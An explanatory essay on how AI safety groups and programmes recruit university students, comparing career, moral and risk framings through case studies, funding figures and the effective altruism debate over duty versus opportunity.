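# Recruiting Students into AI Safety: Career Appeals and Moral Appeals

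## How AI safety recruits students, and three ways of asking them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Some people in the field do technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, studying what happens inside them, and looking for ways to make them do what their developers intend. Others work on policy, such as what governments should require of AI companies and how outsiders could check that companies comply. Much of this work is motivated by existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI ethics is a neighbouring subject with different concerns. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety, directs people elsewhere if they mainly want to study biased hiring software or fairness metrics.

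80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, says the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and credits much of that growth to field-building. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting the people who will do AI safety research or policy work. Students matter a great deal to field-builders because they have not yet settled on a career. But field-builders disagree about how to ask them to join. Some describe a growing profession, some a moral cause, and some a danger that needs people to deal with it.

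### From the poster to the job

On campus, student groups do most of the recruiting. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, began its autumn 2026 round in a typical way, with an interest meeting on August 26 (dinner provided) and a September 6 deadline for its introductory fellowships. Despite the name, an introductory fellowship is an unpaid course of weekly readings and discussion, usually six to eight weeks long.

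MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page describes one in detail. About ten students meet weekly in the group's office with two facilitators, eat dinner, and have no work to do between meetings. Over eight weeks they discuss where AI development is heading, the evidence that models can pursue aims their developers did not intend, how that could cause harm, what researchers and governments might do, and what careers exist. Students who finish can apply for membership, which gives them access to a desk at any hour, computing power, and weekly research discussions. The group also runs weekend retreats with its counterpart at Harvard and, outside term, a bootcamp that teaches people enough to replicate machine-learning papers.

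The next steps are outside the campus group. SPAR, a remote programme, pairs beginners with research mentors. MATS is closer to a job. In *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, it offers twelve weeks of full-time research under a mentor in Berkeley or London, with a stipend of $1,250 a week. Students who prefer policy can apply for fellowships such as those of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The jobs that follow are in AI companies, non-profit research organisations, universities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

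The steps' schedules do not always match. According to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, MATS closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on September 6, 2026. The MIT fellowship began three weeks later, so a student who discovered the subject there had already missed the MATS deadline.

Some people still move along the path quickly. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work at the foundation Coefficient Giving, collected the stories of several people whose work she rates highly. One of them, Adam, joined the Harvard group's reading group, made most of his close friends there, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, applied to MATS, and took time off from his degree to work at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Bergal chose people who had succeeded, so their stories show that the path exists but are little evidence of how many students reach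 the end.

### Three framings

A poster has room for perhaps one reason to come. Imagine three posters for the same eight-week reading group.

The first promises contact with working researchers and a start towards a paid job. This is **career framing**, which means inviting people by telling them what the field offers them, including skills, mentors, publications, pay, jobs and career capital. Career capital is the credentials and contacts that improve a person's later options whether or not they stay in the field.

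The second poster asks students to use their abilities where other people most need them. This is **moral framing**, which appeals to the good people could do or ought to do for others. An opportunity to do good can feel very different from a duty to do it, but both appeals depend on a concern for other people.

The third poster has a warning that companies are building systems they may be unable to control, and that everyone is at risk, including the reader. This is **risk framing**, which means inviting people by describing the danger to them and everyone else, without asking them to hold a particular ethical outlook.

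The framings differ in what a reader must already care about or believe for the invitation to work. Career framing requires only an interest in one's own prospects. A student who thinks the talk of catastrophe is science fiction might still want the mentor and the stipend. That student has no reason to answer the third poster, which depends on belief in the danger but could persuade someone who has never thought about moral philosophy. In practice, moral framing usually requires both a belief that the problem is real and a willingness to choose one's work for other people's sake.

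Real phrases are often harder to classify. AISST, the Harvard group, calls reducing AI risk "one of the most important problems of our time" and adds that it is an exciting problem with openings for many more researchers. "Important" could appeal equally to conscience or to ambition, because ambitious people like important problems. The same is true of "impact", which appears on nearly every recruitment page in the field.

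### Three things that are not framing

Arguments about framing easily turn into arguments about other things, most often whom to admit. A group can appeal to one motive and select for another. BlueDot Impact advertises a course as a "launchpad" for a career, but it turns down more than half of the applicants, including people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word answers. It looks for people who are already doing something about AI risk and suggests they ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" Iliad (2026), which runs programmes in applied mathematics for AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), selects on "estimated mathematical strength". Either organisation could completely rewrite its advertisement without changing its criteria.

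Two groups could recruit students with very different appeals and then assign nearly the same readings. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, presented its spring 2026 programme as a "first step in exploring a career" in technical safety research, and its students studied the standard material, including the catastrophic risks from misaligned AI. Many groups teach similar material because they borrow from the same source. *AI safety university organizing*, a 2024 guide that pooled the views of organisers from 13 groups, recommends BlueDot's curricula as the base for an introductory fellowship.

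Student groups also differ in whether they recruit under the name "effective altruism" or "AI safety". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, so its name is already a kind of moral appeal. But an effective altruism club can still advertise mostly internships, and an AI safety club can talk mostly about duty. Groups can also change their names without changing their programmes. The Virginia group now uses "AI Security" in its site's heading, but the site's description still uses "AI Safety", and the fellowship it offers is still an introduction to AI safety.

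These distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. Suppose that in one term a group drops "effective altruism" from its name, starts asking applicants to have taken a machine-learning course, and mentions jobs on its posters. If different students then turn up, nobody can tell which change caused the difference.

### How the groups came to be separate

Names and framings became linked for historical reasons. Before about 2022, most recruits came through effective altruism. Many in that movement had adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and this led them to the risks of AI. Students who came this way met the moral question first. Catherine, one of the people in Bergal's collection, found 80,000 Hours while searching online for career advice before university. She then read the effective altruist book *Doing Good Better*, joined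 the movement's group at Oxford, and argued about AI with friends there until the subject held her interest. Other recruits came through routes such as the web forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential voice on AI risk.

Separate AI safety groups often began very small. When Gabe, another of Bergal's cases, arrived at Harvard, there was no formal group, only seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team. According to *AI safety university organizing*, the number of such groups worldwide had grown from nearly zero to about 70 within a few years by 2024. Many had split off from effective altruism groups and then become more independent of them, though organisers still disagreed about how separate to be.

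Something similar was happening among adults. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside effective altruism, laments a "tidal wave" of people who once identified with the movement and now describe themselves only as working on AI safety.

Students can still come to AI safety by the older route, through effective altruism clubs. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the revived club at the University of Pennsylvania and its members' determination to save humanity from AI. At the club's first general meeting, students talked about their pre-professional plans. A few months later, in July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* listed Pennsylvania among the universities in need of an AI safety group and found that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one. A Pennsylvania student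 worried about AI would therefore probably have ended up at the effective altruism club, whatever framing suited that student best.

### Who pays

Most of the organisations named so far receive money from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Bergal reports that its team for what it calls capacity-building has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Only part of that money reaches students, since the grants also pay for workspaces, conferences and journalism training, and the team also covers global catastrophes other than AI. The reasoning behind the grants is that a person who brings one equally able friend into the field has roughly doubled their own contribution. In the team's survey of people working on global catastrophic risks, respondents named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

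In July 2025 the foundation handed over its support for AI safety student organisers to Kairos, a small organisation founded the year before. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives organisers money and mentors. Kairos (2026) has since announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and Kairos plans to pay regional organisers and help start groups at more top universities. SPAR, which Kairos also runs, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also grown, though more slowly.

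The biggest grantees that Bergal lists include both the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a moral idea, and MATS, which leads with careers, so this money does not settle the argument about framing.

### Reading the invitations

Three recruitment pages from the second half of 2026 give an idea of how the appeals combine in practice. One belongs to MATS, one to the Virginia group, and the third is BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the page for its main introductory course. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do.)

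| Page | Opens with | Career appeal | Moral appeal | Risk appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Career | "Advance your career in AI alignment & security" | "solving the world's most important problem" | "reducing risks from unaligned artificial intelligence" |
| BlueDot Impact | Moral | "A launchpad for your AI safety career" | "For anyone serious about making AI go well" | Google's chief executive on humanity losing control of AI |
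| Virginia AI Security Initiative | Risk | "clear pathways connecting members with mentors and careers" | "help ensure AI goes well for humanity" | "dedicated to mitigating the risks of advanced AI" |

Some of these labels are judgement calls. "Making AI go well" counts as moral here because it appeals to the reader's concern for an outcome that affects everyone, but the appeal is mild and doesn't mention sacrifice or obligation. Directly beneath it, BlueDot lists employers of its alumni, starting with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so readers quickly see that there may be a career benefit too. Further down, BlueDot mentions a certificate to share on LinkedIn and describes the intended reader as someone who doubts that the companies building AGI have a serious plan.

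MATS, by contrast, puts the career appeal first. Its headline about careers is followed by a testimonial from a former fellow, Naci Cankaya, who begins with what the programme did for his career, network and confidence and ends by calling the work "stupidly ambitious, and infinitely important". The organisation's own line about the world's most important problem appears much further down, as the reason it provides housing and a stipend.

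A single sentence can also make both a moral appeal and a career appeal. In November 2026, BlueDot Impact's home page opened with "Only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well." To a reader with moral motives, this means one more person would make a real difference. A reader thinking about careers may see a field without much competition, and the next large heading, "Build a career in AI safety, fast", supports that reading.

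The framing can depend on how a reader arrives at a page. The main AI page of 80,000 Hours is titled *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, but its preview card on Twitter is titled "AGI poses extreme risks".

All three pages in the table make all three appeals, so the practical dispute is about which one comes first. Web pages probably understate how much the order matters, because a visitor has already clicked and can scroll down to whichever reason suits them. The organisers behind the 2024 guide were most confident about mass emails to university mailing lists, where many students will see only the subject line.

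## The case for presenting AI safety as a career

Joshua Clymer used to do the marketing for the effective altruism group at Columbia University. One of the group's posters had a pretty graphic and a code that students could scan if they wanted to talk about AI. People applied, but not the talented machine-learning students the group was hoping for. In an essay in late 2022, Clymer blamed the offer. He argued that you have to give people something valuable to get them to do something, and that the students he had in mind didn't much value a chance to talk.

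He argues, roughly, that able students are busy and ambitious, and spend their time on whatever builds their careers. A weekly philosophical discussion does little for that, so a group that wants those students has to offer them work that makes them better at machine learning, with people worth learning from and preferably a publication at the end.

Clymer's model was ML @ Berkeley, a student club at the University of California, Berkeley. Its roughly 50 members each spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects. Neither they nor the organisers were paid, and the club admitted about 7% of applicants. Clymer thought students joined because the projects often became real papers and because ambitious people want to work with each other. He knew of one AI safety group trying something similar, at the University of Southern California. Its curriculum combined technical projects with an introduction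 to existential risk, and in its first semester it drew 30 students, all with strong machine-learning backgrounds.

He still wanted students to come to think that AI safety and existential risk were important, but he denied that discussion had to be the main selling point. He allowed that discussion might suit people who would go on to do conceptual research, which is closer to philosophy than to programming. He also thought hard technical work would show organisers who was good. A group could let many people try research and then invest in those who succeeded, instead of guessing from an application form who might do well.

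As Clymer describes it, the Columbia poster offered conversation and made no moral appeal. His comparison is therefore mostly between two programmes, a discussion group and a research club, and only partly between two ways of advertising the same programme. This difference matters for career framing in general, because an organiser who promises mentors and papers has to find them, while one who warns students of a danger needs only a room and some readings.

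### When a career becomes believable

Another argument for career framing is that some people already care about AI safety but can't see how they would make a living from it. This argument doesn't depend on students being self-interested.

Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, includes the story of Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. He had been around effective altruism since his teens but found AI safety "kind of weird and vague", and he expected to go into finance. He nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships, mostly to gather information. He says his research in the first two had little impact, but the one at DeepMind gave him a much clearer sense that "this is a career path". Over the year he came to feel that something big was happening, that he could help, and that he had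 "realistic job options".

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, was given the book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and he chose his later degrees to prepare for safety work. He still wondered whether this was financially responsible and whether he could have a stable career. He told Bergal that once he got a personal grant, there was "no excuse anymore". The grant also encouraged him because it showed that someone else thought he was good enough to bet on.

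Both men had known about AI risk for years, so their stories are better evidence for telling interested students about jobs than for advertising jobs on posters meant to bring newcomers to a first meeting.

The founders of the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia saw what can happen when job options are missing. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh write that their first year, 2024–25, went far better than they had hoped in every respect except careers. Josh had thought it somewhat plausible that students give their careers so little thought that good arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many of them. The group asked participants in its technical introduction how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Between the first and seventh sessions, the average answer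 rose from 3.41 to 3.69, while the median stayed at 3.5. Only 16 people answered the second time, compared with 22 the first, so even this small rise may be due to a change in who answered.

Josh's first explanation was that these careers "don't feel attainable". The university had few interested professors, the city had no significant safety organisation, and the group, unlike Harvard's, had no former members in enviable jobs. Some students also had financial pressures or families who expected something more secure. Whether enough jobs exist is a separate question. Josh also suspected that members did not believe in the problem strongly enough to train for it unpaid, which a list of job openings would not change.

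### Concern that comes later

Supporters of career framing can reply that students don't have to believe AI is dangerous before they join the field. A student might join for the research, spend a year among people who take the danger seriously, and start to take it seriously too.

Adam Kaufman's story gives this some support. He had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. In Bergal's collection, he says that being around smart people who planned careers in AI safety was "probably necessary" for him to consider the work seriously. Their career plans were part of what persuaded him.

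In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv describe a more direct case at Georgia Tech, where their group ran a track on testing language models at the university's main AI hackathon. About half the people who submitted a project to the track later took the introductory fellowship or became engaged members. They had come for a coding competition rather than a meeting about catastrophe, but they had chosen the safety track, and nobody knows how many would have found the group anyway.

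The same organisers thought it was hard to win students' time for a cause "without promising something", which on their campus usually meant a lot of money after graduation. They decided to present the group as smart, professional people working on an important problem. A year later, the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* made the case for a professional image even more strongly. Students compare a club with the prestigious paths already open to them, and a typo or a broken QR code can put them off before they have heard an argument.

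### Researchers and professors

Presenting AI safety as an ordinary profession may matter even more to people who already have a profession. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' suspicion of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A professor can work on a safety problem, or supervise a student who wants to, without joining a movement.

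In a small study of what such people prefer to read, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 authors from leading machine-learning conferences rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers tended to like technical pieces written by other machine-learning researchers. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI systems that seek power, and in their comments they complained of philosophising, speculation and an emphasis on fear. One reader of the study noted that the two least popular pieces were perhaps also the most direct about existential risk. If so, the researchers may have been rejecting the conclusion as much as the style, and an introduction they enjoyed more might have left out the point that people in the field most want them to hear. The study also did not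 test how researchers respond to job offers.

Some organisers want groups to focus on these more experienced people because they expect very capable AI soon. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) recommends approaching graduate students and professors and running selective skills programmes for people who could contribute within two or three years. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people new to AI safety have often done some of its best work and that undergraduates may be the better choice even over two years.

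Graduate students are also hard to recruit. *AI safety university organizing* reports that its organisers were very confident of this, and that some suggested the best way to involve a graduate student was to offer a position as a mentor or leader. Such an offer is a kind of career appeal, but it works only if there are younger students to lead.

### Strong students do come to discussion groups

Clymer's weakest premise is the one about discussion. In the autumn he published his essay, the groups at Harvard and MIT advertised an introductory fellowship of readings and conversation. According to the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), over 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the update, including graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science.

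The organisers had good facilitators, nearly all with some experience of safety research, and advertised through advanced courses and friends of friends. They deliberately presented alignment mainly as a set of unusual technical problems that were also extremely important, rather than as a way to do good. They thought this worked and that other groups should copy it.

Pitching AI safety as an interesting problem may not count as career framing. It is closer to a job advertisement than to a moral appeal, because it tells readers what the field offers them. But many students will spend an evening on an interesting problem without wanting a career in it. Harvard and MIT had a discussion group with a technical pitch, and it recruited the very people Clymer thought discussion groups couldn't get.

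His argument about technical content was better supported. Many fellows named recent work on the inner workings of neural networks as their favourite part of the course, but the course did not cover it until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out.

Oxford's group had a similar experience earlier that year. It launched as part of an AI society instead of an effective altruism group, and *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) reports that outreach to people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach to people interested in effective altruism or longtermism. The founders found it "surprisingly easy" to interest people in AI safety without appealing to either idea. They later withdrew their endorsement of parts of the post. The name, host society and mailing lists changed along with the pitch, so the pitch may explain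 only part of the difference.

### What a machine-learning club can't show

ML @ Berkeley shows that students will work 15 hours a week, unpaid, for skills and papers. But its members joined to get better at machine learning, and nothing in Clymer's account suggests that they cared about safety or would have come to care about it. The club also had Berkeley's students to choose from and a reputation for turning most of them away, which an AI safety group would not automatically gain by copying its projects. One successful club can't show whether career advertisements attract better applicants in general, but researchers have tested this in randomised trials in other professions.

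The University of Southern California trial comes closer, because its students did hear about existential risk. In a comment on the Harvard and MIT update, one of the group's organisers wrote that the technical readings, and especially the coding assignments, seemed to be better received than the conceptual readings. The projects had brought in strong students, as Clymer hoped, but after a semester "a good chunk" of the members were still not convinced that advanced AI posed an existential risk this century, and the organiser planned to put more conceptual discussion back in.

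Georgia Tech's experience also counts against the idea that concern usually comes later. The group reports that almost all of its members who have completed competitive fellowships, or who look likely to stay in the field, "expressed interest in AI safety early on". This may be partly because the organisers give most of their time to people who seem promising and motivated. But if students who joined for career reasons and had little early interest in AI safety regularly became committed researchers, the organisers would probably have noticed some.

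A related worry is that such projects will train people for capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. Clymer responded by putting a demanding training course before the research, so that organisers could see who cared about safety.

Another difficulty is that a club modelled on ML @ Berkeley produces machine-learning researchers, while Kairos now thinks the field's biggest shortage is of generalists, who start and run organisations. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former leader of the Oxford group recalls building a community of technical students who all found research "cooler and higher-status" than organising. When it was time to hand over, hardly anyone was suited to running the group.

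### Finding the projects and the mentors

Student groups that tried to offer research opportunities have mostly found it difficult. *AI safety university organizing* reports "at most mixed success". Some of the organisers who contributed to it doubted that student groups should teach basic research skills, since universities often give undergraduates a better first experience of research. The organisers widely agreed that groups should generally send members to outside programmes such as SPAR and MATS. About 15 organisers voted on a list of claims, and some split their votes.

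| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects are a good next step after the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| Technical bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 |
| Bootcamps should be a few long sessions instead of weekly meetings | 6 | 2 |
| Even introductory courses should include hands-on work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |

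The last two rows count most against Clymer's position. Most of these organisers would not start with technical work, and they would choose a motivated student over a talented one. They were still willing to offer projects and bootcamps later to students who had already shown an interest.

A shortage of mentors usually limits student research programmes. Harvard and MIT paired 20 students with research mentors in 2022, but the programme began late in October and most students did little research. One organiser, answering questions under the update, admitted telling students that some projects were probably useless for alignment and would mainly teach them skills. The organiser also advised groups without experienced mentors against starting research programmes, because a badly supervised project can put a student off the whole subject. Oxford's founders were more hopeful, having found that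 supervising a student project took an expert only about an hour a week.

At British Columbia, Lucy and Josh tried twice to get participants in the introductory course to do short projects. During a mid-term break, a few students expressed interest but none did anything. When they tried again a week before final exams, two people came. The group's technical course did well, though. For seven weeks, 15 students met for four hours every Thursday evening to work through the curriculum of ARENA, a demanding bootcamp in the engineering skills that safety research needs. Few dropped out, which the doctoral student in charge attributed to luck and free dinners, but they got only halfway through the opening chapter.

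Some groups can point to a good deal of published work. AISST (2024) counted over 24 technical papers and policy pieces its members had released since June of that year, many led or substantially shaped by undergraduates. But those members had spent the summer in San Francisco, London, Washington and elsewhere. A Harvard group can credibly promise research partly because its members get into programmes run by others.

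Even the well-connected groups have not started newcomers with research. In summer 2026, newcomers at MIT still began with MAIA's reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), and met a technical hurdle only afterwards, in the hour-long membership application. Oxford's group runs an intensive machine-learning bootcamp, but as a separate summer course of about two weeks, which fits the organisers' preference for long sessions over weekly ones.

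### Georgia Tech tries it and changes course

Georgia Tech's group went further than most towards the model Clymer had in mind, and its two annual accounts show how that turned out.

In 2024–25 no professor at Georgia Tech was actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR filled up quickly. Money could not easily fix this, and Yixiong and Parv describe a new arrangement in which faculty would act as mentors and experienced student organisers would manage the research. More than 30 students answered the first call, and six projects were under way by the summer. The group had also started small study groups based on ARENA, which eight people had joined, most of them planning to become full-time safety researchers. An organiser at the University of Chicago, which was running a similar scheme, said it could bring a beginner's first safety job about a year closer. The Georgia Tech organisers were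 less sure that beginners were applying, because under 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no previous exposure to it.

By July 2026 the organisers were disappointed with much of this. About 40 people had gone through the study groups, but only two were still working with the organisation. It closed the study groups, concluding that a demanding curriculum cannot run with so little contact between organisers and students, and replaced them with workshops of two or three hours. It had also tried six projects with its own organisers as mentors, and expected two to produce something publishable, both far behind schedule. Students readily agreed to take part and then ran out of time. When the organisers instead encouraged people to develop their own proposals from SPAR's list of projects and offered help finding a mentor, no one followed through.

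The group is rewriting its introductory course to spend more time on strategy and on why AI safety matters, and less on technical papers. It wants its speakers to do the same, because audiences found the technical talks narrow and hard to follow. Its technical fellowship kept about half of its participants and its policy fellowship about 85%, although the policy groups' smaller size or other differences could explain the gap.

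But more than 15 members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs over the same period, at places including MATS, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. The organisers attribute much of this to identifying promising people early and talking to them one to one. Parv became an organiser after a dinner with Yixiong and is now METR's chief of staff.

The new leaders at British Columbia are taking the opposite approach. They plan to add a project to every technical and policy programme, list the skills that SPAR and similar programmes require, and give students ready-made research ideas small enough to finish. They also want to hold monthly dinners where students can meet people in Vancouver who already work in AI safety.

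## The case for presenting AI safety as a moral cause

Supporters of moral framing start from the difficulty of telling whether anyone's work in AI safety has made a catastrophe less likely. The catastrophe may never happen, and if it doesn't, nobody will know whose work prevented it. By contrast, a student who joins a group for its mentors and projects can tell within a term whether the group has provided them. An employer can pay people for papers, software or meetings with officials, because it can count them, but it has no way to pay them for reducing the risk. When the work employers pay for isn't the work that reduces the risk, people will choose to reduce the risk only if they care about the result.

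*Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* gives an example from GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good. Suppose an analyst there notices something that makes their last three months of work irrelevant. The analyst could leave it out of the report, and a manager would probably never know. Someone who took the job for the salary has a strong reason to do so. AI safety researchers must have similar chances to hide problems. A researcher who begins to suspect, half a year into a project, that a technique will fail on more capable models can still publish the results on current ones without mentioning the doubt.

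Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, gives a reason to think outsiders will often reward the wrong work. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI system if they can see a serious unsolved problem with it, but they may well release one whose problems are obscure. Solving an obvious problem therefore mostly brings the release forward, and Dai thinks this has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. The distinction between obvious and obscure problems is probably less sharp than that, because working on a half-understood problem is often how other people come to understand it. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, makes a related complaint by retelling the joke about the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment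 researchers would settle on shared methods and make much faster progress, and says this hope is basically dead.

A decent reply to this argument is that people have always got good work from strangers by paying them, and that anyone can read an alignment paper closely, whereas few homeowners can check the wiring behind a wall. But a reviewer can confirm that an experiment is sound without learning whether it was worth doing.

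Employers seem to think motives matter. BlueDot Impact interviewed hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers didn't require years of AI safety experience, but they wanted people who could explain in their own terms why the work mattered, and who had ideally already made career choices to match. One reason was that these small organisations couldn't match the salaries of big technology companies. BlueDot has an interest in this conclusion, because it recommends its own course as a good way to show motivation.

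None of this yet favours a moral poster, because an organisation could advertise jobs and then hire the applicants who care most. The argument for moral framing also requires that the invitation affect what recruits come to care about, or at least which caring people turn up. Matt Reardon worries about this in *The soul of EA is in trouble*. He spoke several times to people who had completed BlueDot's course and were very impressive on paper, but seemed unaware that anyone was concerned about existential risk. The course's most digestible reading on the risks covered discrimination, copyright infringement and malfunctioning autonomous vehicles before it reached anything he considered a real risk. Reardon understands the temptation to give talented people the course they want and hope they catch on once they have jobs. He compares it to a politician who compromises for years to do some good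 eventually, and forgets what the good was. BlueDot's main introductory course now advertises the danger of losing control of AI, so the complaint about its readings may be out of date.

### Changing direction and accepting less

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, began as a climate activist. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he moved on to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. At the time, he was doing a doctorate in physics and helping to run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland. He ranks that group first among his influences, partly because it introduced him to a community whose values he endorsed. MATS leads with careers on its web page, but Kidd himself came to the field by asking which problem mattered most.

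William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that the movement's members tend to achieve more in AI safety than other technical researchers do, because they look for important work that almost nobody is doing and will make personal sacrifices to do it. Most of his examples are confidential, but he names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who was willing to give up a large fraction of his family's wealth to speak freely. MacAskill also quotes a list of prominent safety researchers who are at least close to effective altruism. The list is weak evidence, because the movement was for years one of the main ways into the field, and many senior people would have come through it whatever their motives.

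MacAskill has a better argument about work that isn't yet a career. He wants more people to study whether AI systems have welfare, how a few people might use AI to seize power, and what AI-driven persuasion could do to public debate. Technical safety research has fellowships such as MATS and, at some employers, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares, but many of these other subjects offer almost no way in. He says this reminds him of the state of work on AI takeover risk in about 2014. A recruiter can't honestly promise students a career in a subject with hardly any employers, so the first students to take it up will need another reason to do so.

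*Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* makes a similar case for animal charities, arguing that staff who share the mission are more willing to accept below-market pay and to stay when funding falls or the organisation's reputation suffers. This sounds plausible for AI safety too, though employers have an interest in believing it.

### Duty and opportunity

Effective altruists have argued for more than a decade over whether a moral appeal has to tell people what they ought to do, as many people assume it does.

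The case for duty goes back to Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. As Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* explains, he compares our situation to walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He thinks it is seriously wrong to live in luxury while distant strangers die, though most people consider giving to them generous but optional.

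In GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (2013), co-founder Holden Karnofsky described a very different motive. He denied that he and his fellow co-founder had sacrificed anything by leaving finance, since they found the new work more interesting and the pay cut hardly affected how they lived. He was excited by finding important problems that too few people were working on, and said he would have trouble staying interested in one cause if he thought he could do more good in another. He hoped others would also come to effective altruism out of excitement rather than guilt.

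Karnofsky's appeal promises the reader a more enjoyable life, but it is still a moral appeal, because his excitement depended on there being people he could help. The word "opportunity" on a poster can therefore mean either a chance to do good or a chance to get ahead, and students have to work out which.

In the comments, a reader asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up passionate about a soup kitchen and bored by GiveWell. He said it would be a tough decision and that he might well choose the soup kitchen. In a 2015 book quoted in *Excited vs. obligatory altruism*, Singer asked why the decision would be tough if passion were all that counted. He suggested that Karnofsky's reasoning was also playing a role, as it should. Organisers face a similar problem in practice, because a student who joins for the excitement of studying neural networks may keep studying them after a duller problem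 has become more urgent.

In 2017, MacAskill compared effective altruism to science, which is a project and not a set of moral claims. His later paper, *Defining Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019), likewise left out any statement of how much people must give. Two of his reasons were that people with many different moral views could then accept the definition, and that the movement's leaders preferred it. In a 2015 survey, 80% of leaders opposed including sacrifice in the definition and 12.5% favoured it. A 2017 survey asked 1,843 members whether they thought of effective altruism more as an opportunity or an obligation, without letting them choose both. Moral duty or obligation was chosen by 56.5%, and opportunity by 37.7%. The two surveys asked different questions, but together they suggest that people can still feel a duty after leaders have removed it from the official description.

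Amy Berg (2024) finds it odd that effective altruists, as officially described, are strict about how well people should give but lenient about how much. She finds some of the possible justifications flimsy and concludes that effective altruism probably is, or ought to be, more demanding than some of its proponents say. According to *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, a reply to MacAskill, a movement can also fail by demanding too little to give people a strong sense of purpose, especially if they aren't very altruistic to begin with. Organisers who remove every demand to attract such people may be making a mistake.

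In *Altruistic motivations*, Nate Soares (2015) rejected appeals to both duty and opportunity. He was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. He thought guilt and shame were poor motivators. Talk of exciting opportunities also disturbed him, and he compared it to a stranger bringing the great news that a bomb will destroy Tokyo unless you wire $500 to disarm it. Soares told his readers to drop their obligations and do what they wanted. If they then found that they needed the world to be different, he would be honoured to have them at his side. This is also a moral appeal, though it would be hard to state briefly in recruitment material.

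### What happens when a field becomes prestigious

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, once described two ways to make AI safety prestigious, in a remark that another forum user later quoted. One way is for people to come to respect serious work on the alignment problem. The other, which is often easier, is to change what "AI safety" means until it includes something more obviously respectable, such as fixing problems with self-driving cars.

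The commenter was happy for people within the field to admire those who made real contributions, but worried about large amounts of money and status from outside. These attract people who want both but don't necessarily understand how to help, and once they join, they have a reason to change the field so that they can get ahead in it. On this view, a career poster could do harm even if every recruit were competent and pleasant, because enough of them together might change what everyone else counts as good work.

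The field has become more attractive to ambitious people. Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021) describes AI safety as almost entirely a volunteer effort until about 2013, and as professional and prestigious by 2021. ("Scenius" is the creativity of a small, friendly group.) Its author wondered whether people who missed the old atmosphere should find another small field and leave this one to the prestige-seekers. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says even pointing out promising research is tricky, because people adopt its name and change the meaning to attract talent or investment, or to fend off political attacks.

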